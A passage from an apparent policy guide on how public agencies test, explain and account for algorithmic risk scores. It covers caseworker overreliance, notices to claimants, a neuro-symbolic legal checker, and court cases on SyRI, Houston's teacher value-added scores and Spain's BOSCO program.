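Call screeners in Allegheny County, who decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate, also saw a score without an explanation, but they often did not follow it when it was wrong. If the Allegheny Family Screening Tool rates a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more out of 20, it marks the report as a "mandatory" investigation, and a screener needs a supervisor's approval to close the report.

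After the launch in August 2016, a technical fault fed wrong data into some scores. For example, some database queries returned zeros for families who had a record. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with what the screeners had done.

Screeners investigated 66% of all reports that the tool marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those it had marked by mistake. They were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. The county offered services in more than half of the investigated cases where the score was too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases in that range. This is evidence that the screeners had recognised real risk and not merely guessed the correct score.

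The screeners could do this without knowing that the tool was faulty. They heard the calls and could look up the correct records in the county's data system. Many had also learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that if an explanation had shown screeners the wrong zeros, they might have discovered the fault, but they might also have trusted the summary and stopped looking at the original records.

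The results are encouraging, but screeners still investigated most of the reports that the tool had wrongly marked as mandatory. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research in which screeners had received little information about how the tool worked, considered it unreliable and made a game of figuring it out together. It also cites a study in which screeners reduced the racial bias in the tool's recommendations by overriding some of them.

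The agencies differed in too many ways for a comparison to show what caused the different outcomes. But both withheld reasons, so the lack of an explanation can't by itself account for the failure in the Netherlands. An agency should also ask what independent evidence its staff can see, and whether they have the time and authority to act on it.

### When agreement rises and accuracy falls

How often staff accept a system's advice is a poor measure of success, though many agencies can easily count it. A hypothetical test shows why. The benefits agency takes 100 closed files for which it now knows whether the claim contained an error. Its model was right about 80 of them and wrong about 20. Three groups of caseworkers judge the files.

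| Average per caseworker | No AI | Score alone | Score with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the model is right (80 files) | 65 | 72 | 75 |
| Correct when the model is wrong (20 files) | 13 | 12 | 5 |
| All correct decisions | 78 | 84 | 80 |
| Decisions that match the model's | 72 | 80 | 90 |

With the explanation, caseworkers' agreement with the model rises from 80% to 90%, but their accuracy falls from 84% to 80%, no better than the model alone. Correct overrides, where a caseworker rightly rejects the model's advice, fall from 12 to 5. Unaided caseworkers correctly decided 13 of the files that the model got wrong.

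Whether the explanation does more harm than good also depends on how often the model is wrong:

accuracy = (1 − e) × a + e × o

Here e is the model's error rate, a is the share of correct advice that caseworkers follow, and o is the share of wrong advice that they override. In the example, adding the explanation to the score raises a from 90% to about 94% but lowers o from 60% to 25%. If the model were wrong in only 5% of cases, accuracy would be 88.5% with the score alone and 90.3% with the explanation. The explanation improves accuracy when the error rate is below about 10% and reduces it when the rate is higher.

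An agency that deliberately includes many model errors in a test therefore has to adjust the result to the error rate in its normal work. Even then, a better average may not justify giving the explanation, because caseworkers would let three out of four wrong results stand, including some where people are wrongly accused of an error. Caseworkers may also become less watchful when mistakes are rare, so their override rate could be lower in daily work than in the test.

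### How to design a test

The comparison needs all three groups. The agency needs the group without AI to tell whether the system helps at all, and the group that sees only the score to separate the effect of the explanation from that of the score. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) used this design for mock parole decisions. Its 48 online participants worked under all three conditions, in varied order so that practice didn't favour one of them. A small agency can do the same with its own staff, as long as nobody sees the same file twice. The study used randomly generated explanations, but an agency should test the ones it plans to use.

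The files should be real, closed cases, so that the test can't affect anyone's benefit. Some should contain known model errors with realistic causes, such as a payroll file that arrived a month late. "The incomes do not match" is then a faithful explanation of the score, but it may strengthen the caseworker's suspicion. To find the mistake, she has to notice the dates on the two records.

The agency could therefore add a fourth group that sees the score with the underlying records. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment with 208 online workers that supports giving people access to the evidence. Participants who said they relied heavily on the AI tended to use its explanations, while those who said they relied on it less were more likely to use the evidence. This is only an association, so it doesn't show that providing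 evidence makes people less dependent on AI.

Caseworkers can also record their own judgement before they see the score. In one of the apartment experiments, people who did this were better at correcting the transparent model's mistakes than participants in the earlier experiments. It also lets the agency measure how far the advice moves them:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's estimate − first estimate|

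If a caseworker first puts the chance of an error at 20%, sees a score of 60% and settles on 40%, the weight given to the score is 0.5. The agency can compare this weight for right and wrong scores. A helpful explanation should increase it for right scores and reduce it for wrong ones.

The agency should mainly measure the share of wrong advice that caseworkers override and the share of right advice that they reject. It should also record how long they take to decide and how confident they are, and ask for a short reason for each override, because a caseworker can reject a wrong score for a bad reason. To test for selective adherence, it can give different caseworkers files that are identical except for the name or nationality.

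Small tests can easily miss a real effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in correct overrides from 60% to 50%, at the usual 5% significance level, the agency needs about 385 decisions on wrong advice in each group. That is 20 caseworkers per group if each judges 20 such files. The agency needs more caseworkers if they differ a lot, because 20 decisions by one person then provide less information than 20 decisions by different people.

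### Do laboratory tests underestimate trained staff?

Officials may object that an online worker guessing apartment prices has little in common with a caseworker who has handled claims for ten years. The evidence from Allegheny supports this objection, since the screeners there used skills and records that no laboratory participant would have had. So does the 2026 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which online workers tended to benefit less from AI than other participants. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that people may behave differently when a real child's safety is at stake.

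But experience doesn't reliably protect against bad advice. The Los Angeles caseworkers had four years of experience on average, and more years were only weakly associated with better answers. They were working outside their daily routine, though, and only about half the questions resembled situations they met with clients. Mistakes can also be harder to spot in an office than in a laboratory. De-Arteaga and colleagues review research showing that time pressure and complex tasks can increase overreliance.

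Field trials could help settle the matter, but few exist. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors through Predictive Modeling* (AEA RCT Registry, 2026), registered in August 2026 and due to run until March 2027, will test whether a predictive model finds food-benefit payment errors better than the current rules for choosing cases to review. It may therefore provide little evidence about explanations.

Until there is more evidence, an agency can test its own trained staff at their normal pace and repeat the test some months after launch. It should report the results for new recruits separately. The Allegheny screeners had learned to assess cases before they saw a score, and recruits who have always had scores may never learn to do so unaided. Regular practice on files without scores would help new caseworkers learn this skill and show the agency whether experienced ones are losing it.

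## Answering an appeal, a court or an outside auditor

A caseworker who doubts a score can open the file, but a claimant who wants to appeal often has only the notice the agency sent her. Judges and auditors depend on what the agency kept and is willing to hand over. The agency therefore has to explain its decisions in a way that outsiders can check.

### Two notices for the same decision

Suppose the fictional benefits agency checks a claim that scored 60%, and the caseworker finds an overpayment. The claimant reported earnings of €900 for March, but her payslip shows €1,100. The agency reduces the benefit by 50 cents for every euro earned, so she received €100 too much.

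A poor notice might read:

> Our system gave your claim a risk score of 60%. The main factors were an income mismatch (30 points) and late income reports (25 points). You must repay €100.

The points are correct SHAP shares, measured from a claim with neither feature. But they don't show the claimant which incomes the agency compared or how it calculated the €100. They don't add up to 60 because the notice omits the starting score of 5%. The agency also gives the score as the reason for the debt and cites no benefits rule.

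A usable notice is longer:

> You must repay €100 of your benefit for March. You reported earnings of €900, but your payslip shows €1,100. Rule 12 reduces the benefit by 50 cents for every euro you earn, so we paid you €100 too much. Our caseworker J. Bakker made this decision after reading your payslip. A computer system had selected your claim for a check because you reported your income late and the amount did not match your employer's payroll record. Together, these gave your claim a score of 60%, and we check claims that score above 30%. The caseworker did not use this score as evidence. If you had earned €900 in March, you would owe nothing. If you had reported on time, your score would have been 20% and we would not have checked your claim, but we would still have paid you €100 too much. If you disagree, you can write to us by 14 July. For example, you can tell us if part of the payment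 was for travel costs, which do not count as earnings. You can ask for copies of the payslip, the payroll record and the caseworker's notes. You do not have to repay anything until we have answered.

The fourth paragraph covers both the selection and the debt because different facts would have changed each one. If the agency had mentioned only the late report, the claimant might have thought she owed €100 as a penalty for lateness.

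Each statement needs a record behind it, so that an appeal body doesn't have to take the agency's word for it.

| Statement in the notice | Record that supports it |
|---|---|
| She earned €1,100 in March | The payslip and the date it arrived |
| Each euro earned reduces the benefit by 50 cents | The text of the rule as it stood in March |
| A caseworker decided after reading the payslip | Her dated note, with her reasons |
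| The claim scored 60% | A log of the inputs, model version and threshold |
| An on-time report would have scored 20% | A saved run of the same model with that one change |

If the claimant appeals and shows that €200 of the payment was for travel, the agency should cancel the debt, even though the model still gives her claim 60% and the explanation of her selection is still correct. Defending the model would not answer her appeal, which is about the debt.

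### Checking a notice against the law

A notice can be clear but give a reason that doesn't legally support the decision. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, tested software that looks for this fault. The software is "neuro-symbolic" because it combines a neural network, here a language model, with formal logic. They applied it to CalFresh, California's food benefits programme, in which counties must send people a notice explaining each decision.

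The software works in four steps:

1. A language model, OpenAI's o1, translates each eligibility rule into a logical formula. The software stores the formula with a reference to the rule.
2. The same model translates the county's stated reason into a formula that uses the same terms.
3. The software adds the facts of the case, such as income and household size.
4. A solver, a program that works out whether a set of statements can all be true together, tests the rules, reason, facts and outcome. If they conflict, it returns a small set of rules involved in the conflict.

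One case concerned a man living alone in San Diego County who had $728.11 a month in wages and $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits. The county ended his food benefits because his income was too high. The rule in question is, in symbols,

gross income > limit for the household size ⇒ not eligible

His total of $2,678.41 was above the $2,082 limit the researchers entered, so the solver found the notice consistent with the law. When they changed the outcome to "eligible" but kept the reason, the solver reported a contradiction and identified the income rule.

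The full test used 50 published appeal decisions, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. The original case files weren't available, so the researchers reconstructed the notices from the decisions. They ran each case once as it was and once with the outcome reversed. The solver gave the right answer every time in four areas and 90% of the time on student status.

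The software was less good at identifying the rule responsible. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla measured this with the F1 score, which is high only if the software returns the relevant rules and few others. The scores ranged from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship, where 1 is perfect.

These tests were easy, because a reviewer can see without software that excess income is not a reason to approve a claim. The faults in real notices are usually subtler. In the San Diego case, for example, the county's calculation listed a limit of $1,354, while the researchers used $2,082, which applies to households with a different status. The man's income was over both limits, so the discrepancy did not affect the result. For someone with an income of $1,700, the limit would have decided the case, and a solver with the wrong limit would have approved a bad notice or rejected a good one.

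The solver also doesn't check the facts, so it would have accepted the fictional notice about the €100 debt even though the payslip included travel costs. It can't verify that the stated reason was the one the caseworker acted on. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla point out that a contradiction means the justification fails, not that the decision was wrong, and that formal rules can't fully capture legal standards that leave room for discretion.

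An agency could still use such software to catch mistakes before it sends a notice. If the fictional notice had demanded €200, the solver would have calculated only €100 from the rule and the two incomes.

### SyRI: a risk report that nobody could check

Some agencies don't send a notice. The Dutch government used a system called SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) to link records held by different authorities and pick out people for fraud investigations. Civil society groups, two individuals and a trade union confederation brought the case against it, which The Hague District Court decided in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020).

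Municipalities, the tax authority, benefits agencies and others could ask the social affairs minister to run SyRI on their combined data. The law allowed SyRI to use many kinds of data, including data on work, taxes, property, housing and civic integration. If the analysis linked someone to an increased risk of fraud or other unlawful conduct, the minister sent the authorities a "risk report" on that person. Of 21 completed projects that had used SyRI or its precursors by 2014, 19 focused on particular neighbourhoods, so people could come under scrutiny partly because of where they lived.

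The minister kept a register of risk reports, and people could ask whether they were in it. But the authorities didn't separately tell people they were in it, even after an investigation. A resident visited by investigators might never suspect that a computer had selected her, and so would have no reason to ask.

The State withheld SyRI's risk model and its indicators from the public and the judges, arguing that people who knew them could adapt their behaviour. The judges therefore could not verify the State's description of how SyRI worked.

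On 5 February 2020 the court held that the legislation violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. It accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found that the legislation did not strike a fair balance between that aim and people's privacy. The court found the use of SyRI "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" and declared that the legislation had no binding effect. According to Privacy First, one of the claimants, the government did not appeal, so the judgment became final.

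People weren't told that SyRI had flagged them, and nobody outside government had the model or the means to test it. The court didn't find that SyRI had picked out the wrong people, and it could hardly have done so without the model. It objected to the legislation "in its current form", so the judgment doesn't rule out every risk model. A government that wants to use one has to let someone independent check it.

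### Houston: a score that teachers could not recalculate

Teachers in Houston, Texas, received their scores and general descriptions of the method, but argued that this wasn't enough to find a mistake.

From 2011 the Houston school district rated teachers partly by "value added", an estimate of how much a teacher had improved pupils' test results. The software company SAS compared the progress of a teacher's pupils with the statewide average, using a system called EVAAS. It then calculated

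index = value-added score / standard error of the score

A teacher with an index below −2 received the lowest of five ratings. Indexes of −2.01 and −1.99 therefore led to different ratings, although an expert for the teachers saw no meaningful difference between them.

In 2012 the district set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of teachers rated ineffective, and over the next few years between 20% and 25% of such teachers left annually. A union and nine teachers sued. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) reports that SAS treated its code as a trade secret and didn't disclose it even to the district, which never verified the scores. The teachers' expert had far more access than any teacher and still couldn't reproduce the scores.

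To check her score, a teacher would have needed other pupils' data as well as the code, because each score depended on the results of many other pupils. The district also told teachers that it wouldn't correct an individual score, because it would have to pay SAS to run the whole analysis again and everyone else's results might change. The judge called this a "house-of-cards fragility".

He relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after a drug test. The laboratory had destroyed their urine samples, and an appeals court held that they should have had the chance to test the samples themselves. A description of the laboratory's methods was no substitute. In the same way, the Houston teachers knew roughly how SAS calculated scores but couldn't check whether it had calculated theirs correctly.

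On 4 May 2017 the judge sent to trial the claim that the district had denied teachers a fair procedure by giving them no way to check how their scores were calculated. He rejected the other claims, including the argument that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational basis for judging teachers, because the US constitution permits governments to use "blunt tools". The ruling did not settle whether value-added scores measure good teaching.

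The parties settled in October 2017, so there was no trial. According to the union's announcement, republished by the education historian Ravitch (2017), the district agreed not to use value-added scores to dismiss a teacher who can't independently test or challenge the score. The district also paid $237,000 in legal fees, as American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017) reports. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016. The American Federation of Teachers expected the settlement to end such dismissals in practice, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

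### BOSCO: a program that gave no reasons

In Spain, the dispute was about BOSCO, a program that applies legal rules to check whether people qualify for the *bono social*, a discount on electricity for vulnerable consumers. An electricity company enters the applicant's details, and the program returns one of three results: she meets the requirements, she doesn't, or the program couldn't complete the check. It gives a reason only for the third result.

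The Spanish foundation Civio asked the government for BOSCO's documentation and source code in 2018. Spain's transparency council ordered the ministry to release the technical specification and test results but not the code. Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024) explains that the foundation used these documents to find errors in the program, which it reported to the government. According to Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, those errors had prevented eligible people from getting the discount. Civio wanted the code so it could check for more errors.

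Two courts refused access to the code, citing intellectual property and security. A government IT official had testified that attackers could study the code for unknown weaknesses and reach databases on income, disability and victims of gender violence. The appeal court also thought citizens were protected anyway, because they could challenge the legality of each decision, whatever software had produced it.

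Spain's highest court overturned these rulings on 11 September 2025. In *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (Tribunal Supremo, 2025), the judges accepted that security can justify secrecy in some cases, but found that the government had not described the risks well enough. Publishing code can also improve security, because outsiders may find weaknesses that the agency can repair. The judges noted that Spain had published the code of its COVID-19 contact-tracing app.

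The Tribunal Supremo held that the right to challenge each decision in court was not enough protection. An applicant who receives a refusal without reasons can't easily say what is wrong with it, and an automated program repeats any error in every similar case. The ministry had explained what BOSCO was supposed to do, but the court held that people could verify that the program's instructions matched the law only if they had access to the code.

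The applicants didn't have the reasons for the decisions, and Civio had no access to the code. The judges said that transparency may "sometimes" require such access, so the judgment doesn't give everyone a right to the code of every public system. The judges also distinguished access to code from the GDPR's duty to explain the logic of automated decisions.

Civio won the case, but it reported in its annual review that the government had still not delivered the code by the end of 2025. Vink (2026), in *Hidden automated decisions for social services*, wrote in August that Civio was preparing new requests for other public algorithms and recording the arguments agencies used to resist such requests.

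BOSCO's code is close to a full explanation because people wrote its rules, and a programmer can compare each condition with the regulation. The same disclosure order would achieve much less for a neural network, because nobody can usefully read its parameters. A court that wants the public to be able to check such a system would also have to let somebody run it and examine its results.

### What an auditor needs beyond an explanation

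An appeal concerns one decision, while an auditor looks for patterns across many. Each year, the fictional benefits agency checks about 160 people whose claims are correct. Suppose 100 of them are seasonal workers, although seasonal workers make only 5% of all claims. Even if all 160 people received clear and truthful letters, an auditor who read every letter might miss the pattern, because the letters don't mention seasonal work.

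To find it, she needs data on all 10,000 claims, including those the agency didn't check, and a lawful way to identify the groups she wants to compare. She also needs the results of checking a random sample of unflagged claims to estimate how many errors the model missed.

The auditor must be able to run the model on cases she chooses herself. If the agency picks them, it can avoid the ones the model gets wrong. She should test the version the agency used when it made the decisions under review, with the thresholds in force at the time. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Stephen Casper and colleagues, 2024) argues that running a system from outside isn't enough and that auditors should also see its internals, documentation and development records. Rotterdam's audit office, for example, couldn't trace the ethical choices behind the city's welfare model.

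Appeals are another source of evidence. If claimants win 30% of appeals against debts raised after the system flagged a claim, but only 10% of other appeals, the flags may be influencing caseworkers too much. An auditor can use this difference to decide which files to read first, but it isn't proof, because people in the two groups may choose to appeal for different reasons.

Finally, the auditor needs enough independence to report what she finds. In Houston, both the district and the vendor had reasons not to look for errors, because a correction would have cost money and could have changed other teachers' ratings. An agency's contract with the vendor should give the auditor the right to examine the system and publish her conclusions, even if some of the evidence stays confidential.

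### Secrecy, gaming and privacy

Vendors argue that they can't earn back their investment if competitors can read their code. The Houston judge accepted that the constitution doesn't let teachers put SAS out of business, but added that SAS's trade secrets don't entitle a district to violate its employees' rights. His remedy was to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". Under that remedy, a public body may not base dismissals on code that the vendor keeps secret. In the Spanish case, the government owned the program, so the court could order disclosure without taking anything from a private company.

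An agency that can't get access to its vendor's model may have to stop using it once a dispute begins. Agencies therefore have a practical reason to settle access before they buy.

The argument about gaming is that people will avoid detection if they know what a system looks for. The seriousness of this risk depends on the feature. If the benefits agency announces that late reports raise the score, more people may report on time, which is what the agency wants. If a model relies on a feature unrelated to entitlement, such as the number of emails a person has sent to the city, people can change it without becoming more honest. That is also a reason to doubt whether the model should use the feature.

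Exact tolerances are more sensitive. Suppose the agency ignores income differences of less than €50. A claimant who knew this could hide €49 a month and gain €24.50 in benefit. The agency could reasonably keep the figure out of its leaflets and still give it to a court or an auditor. It could also check some claims at random, so that claimants who stay below the limit might still be checked.

The risk that applicants would game the program was a weak argument for keeping BOSCO secret, because the law already states who qualifies for the discount. Applicants can't gain anything by learning that the program follows the law, and they need to know if it doesn't.

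Privacy is a harder problem because an outsider sometimes can't check one person's result without seeing other people's data. To check a single rating, a Houston teacher would have needed the test scores of thousands of children. Removing names doesn't always protect people, because only one person in a small town may have a particular combination of age, district, number of children and benefit history.

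The agency can let an independent expert examine the data on its own premises and report only the result. A claimant would then learn whether her score was correct without seeing anyone else's file. She has to trust the expert, so she should have a say in who it is. The review of trade secrets that the Court of Justice required in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* works in a similar way.

### Public registers

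People can't ask about a system they have never heard of. Public registers of algorithms are meant to solve this problem, and the UK and the Netherlands both have a national one.

UK public bodies use a standard form, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, to describe a tool's purpose, data, supplier and human oversight. The government made it mandatory for central departments in February 2024. Almost a year later, the register contained only 33 records, as the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee noted in 2025. The rules allow exemptions, such as for national security.

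The Dutch register opened in December 2022 and includes many simple rule-based systems as well as AI. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems at 70 central government organisations and found only 5% of them in the register. Registration was not yet a general legal duty, so leaving a system out did not always break a rule.

Both registers have grown since then, but the number of entries is a poor way to compare them. A country that registers every simple calculation will have a longer list than one that registers only influential tools, and could still leave out its most controversial system. The Court of Audit used a more informative method, checking how many of the systems in use were on the list.

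An entry can also be out of date or too optimistic. Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check described the model as fairer than the existing process, but new biases then appeared in the live pilot. A register should therefore give the date and method of each test. It should also keep entries for withdrawn systems, because someone who lost a benefit in 2023 may need to know in 2026 which model selected her.

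Even a complete entry can't explain an individual decision. A claimant can learn from it that a model exists and whom to ask, and a journalist can use it to write a precise request for documents.

### Do people trust a system more if they can see the code?

Access to code and a reasoned explanation also affect people's trust differently. Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen, a public administration researcher, compared the two in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023). Participants read about an algorithm involved in either refusing a visa or suspecting someone of welfare fraud. The descriptions varied in whether outsiders could access the algorithm and whether the person affected received an explanation of the decision.

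Explanations had a stronger effect on trust than access did. They also made people trust the human official somewhat more, as well as the algorithm. But the results differed between the two scenarios, so an agency can't assume an explanation will reassure people in every kind of case. Officials have more discretion in a fraud investigation than in a visa decision based on fixed criteria, and a person under suspicion may care more about clearing her name than about how the computer works.

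Access probably had less effect because most people can't read code. They can still benefit from access if someone else does the reading, as BOSCO's applicants did when Civio found errors in the program's documents. A survey of trust would not measure that benefit.

Such an experiment also cannot show that the explanation was right. The participants read invented cases that they could not check, so a convincing false explanation might have raised their trust just as much. Under Robodebt, a person who trusted the department's letter could end up paying a debt she didn't owe.

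An agency that judges its notices by how many people complain can mistake a harmful change for an improvement. Suppose it makes 100 wrong decisions a year, and 40 of the people affected appeal successfully. It then rewrites its notices in a warmer tone, and successful appeals fall to 20 while the number of wrong decisions stays the same. A survey might show that trust has risen, but 20 more people a year are left with a wrong decision. The agency would discover this only if an independent reviewer re-examined a random sample of the decisions that nobody appealed.
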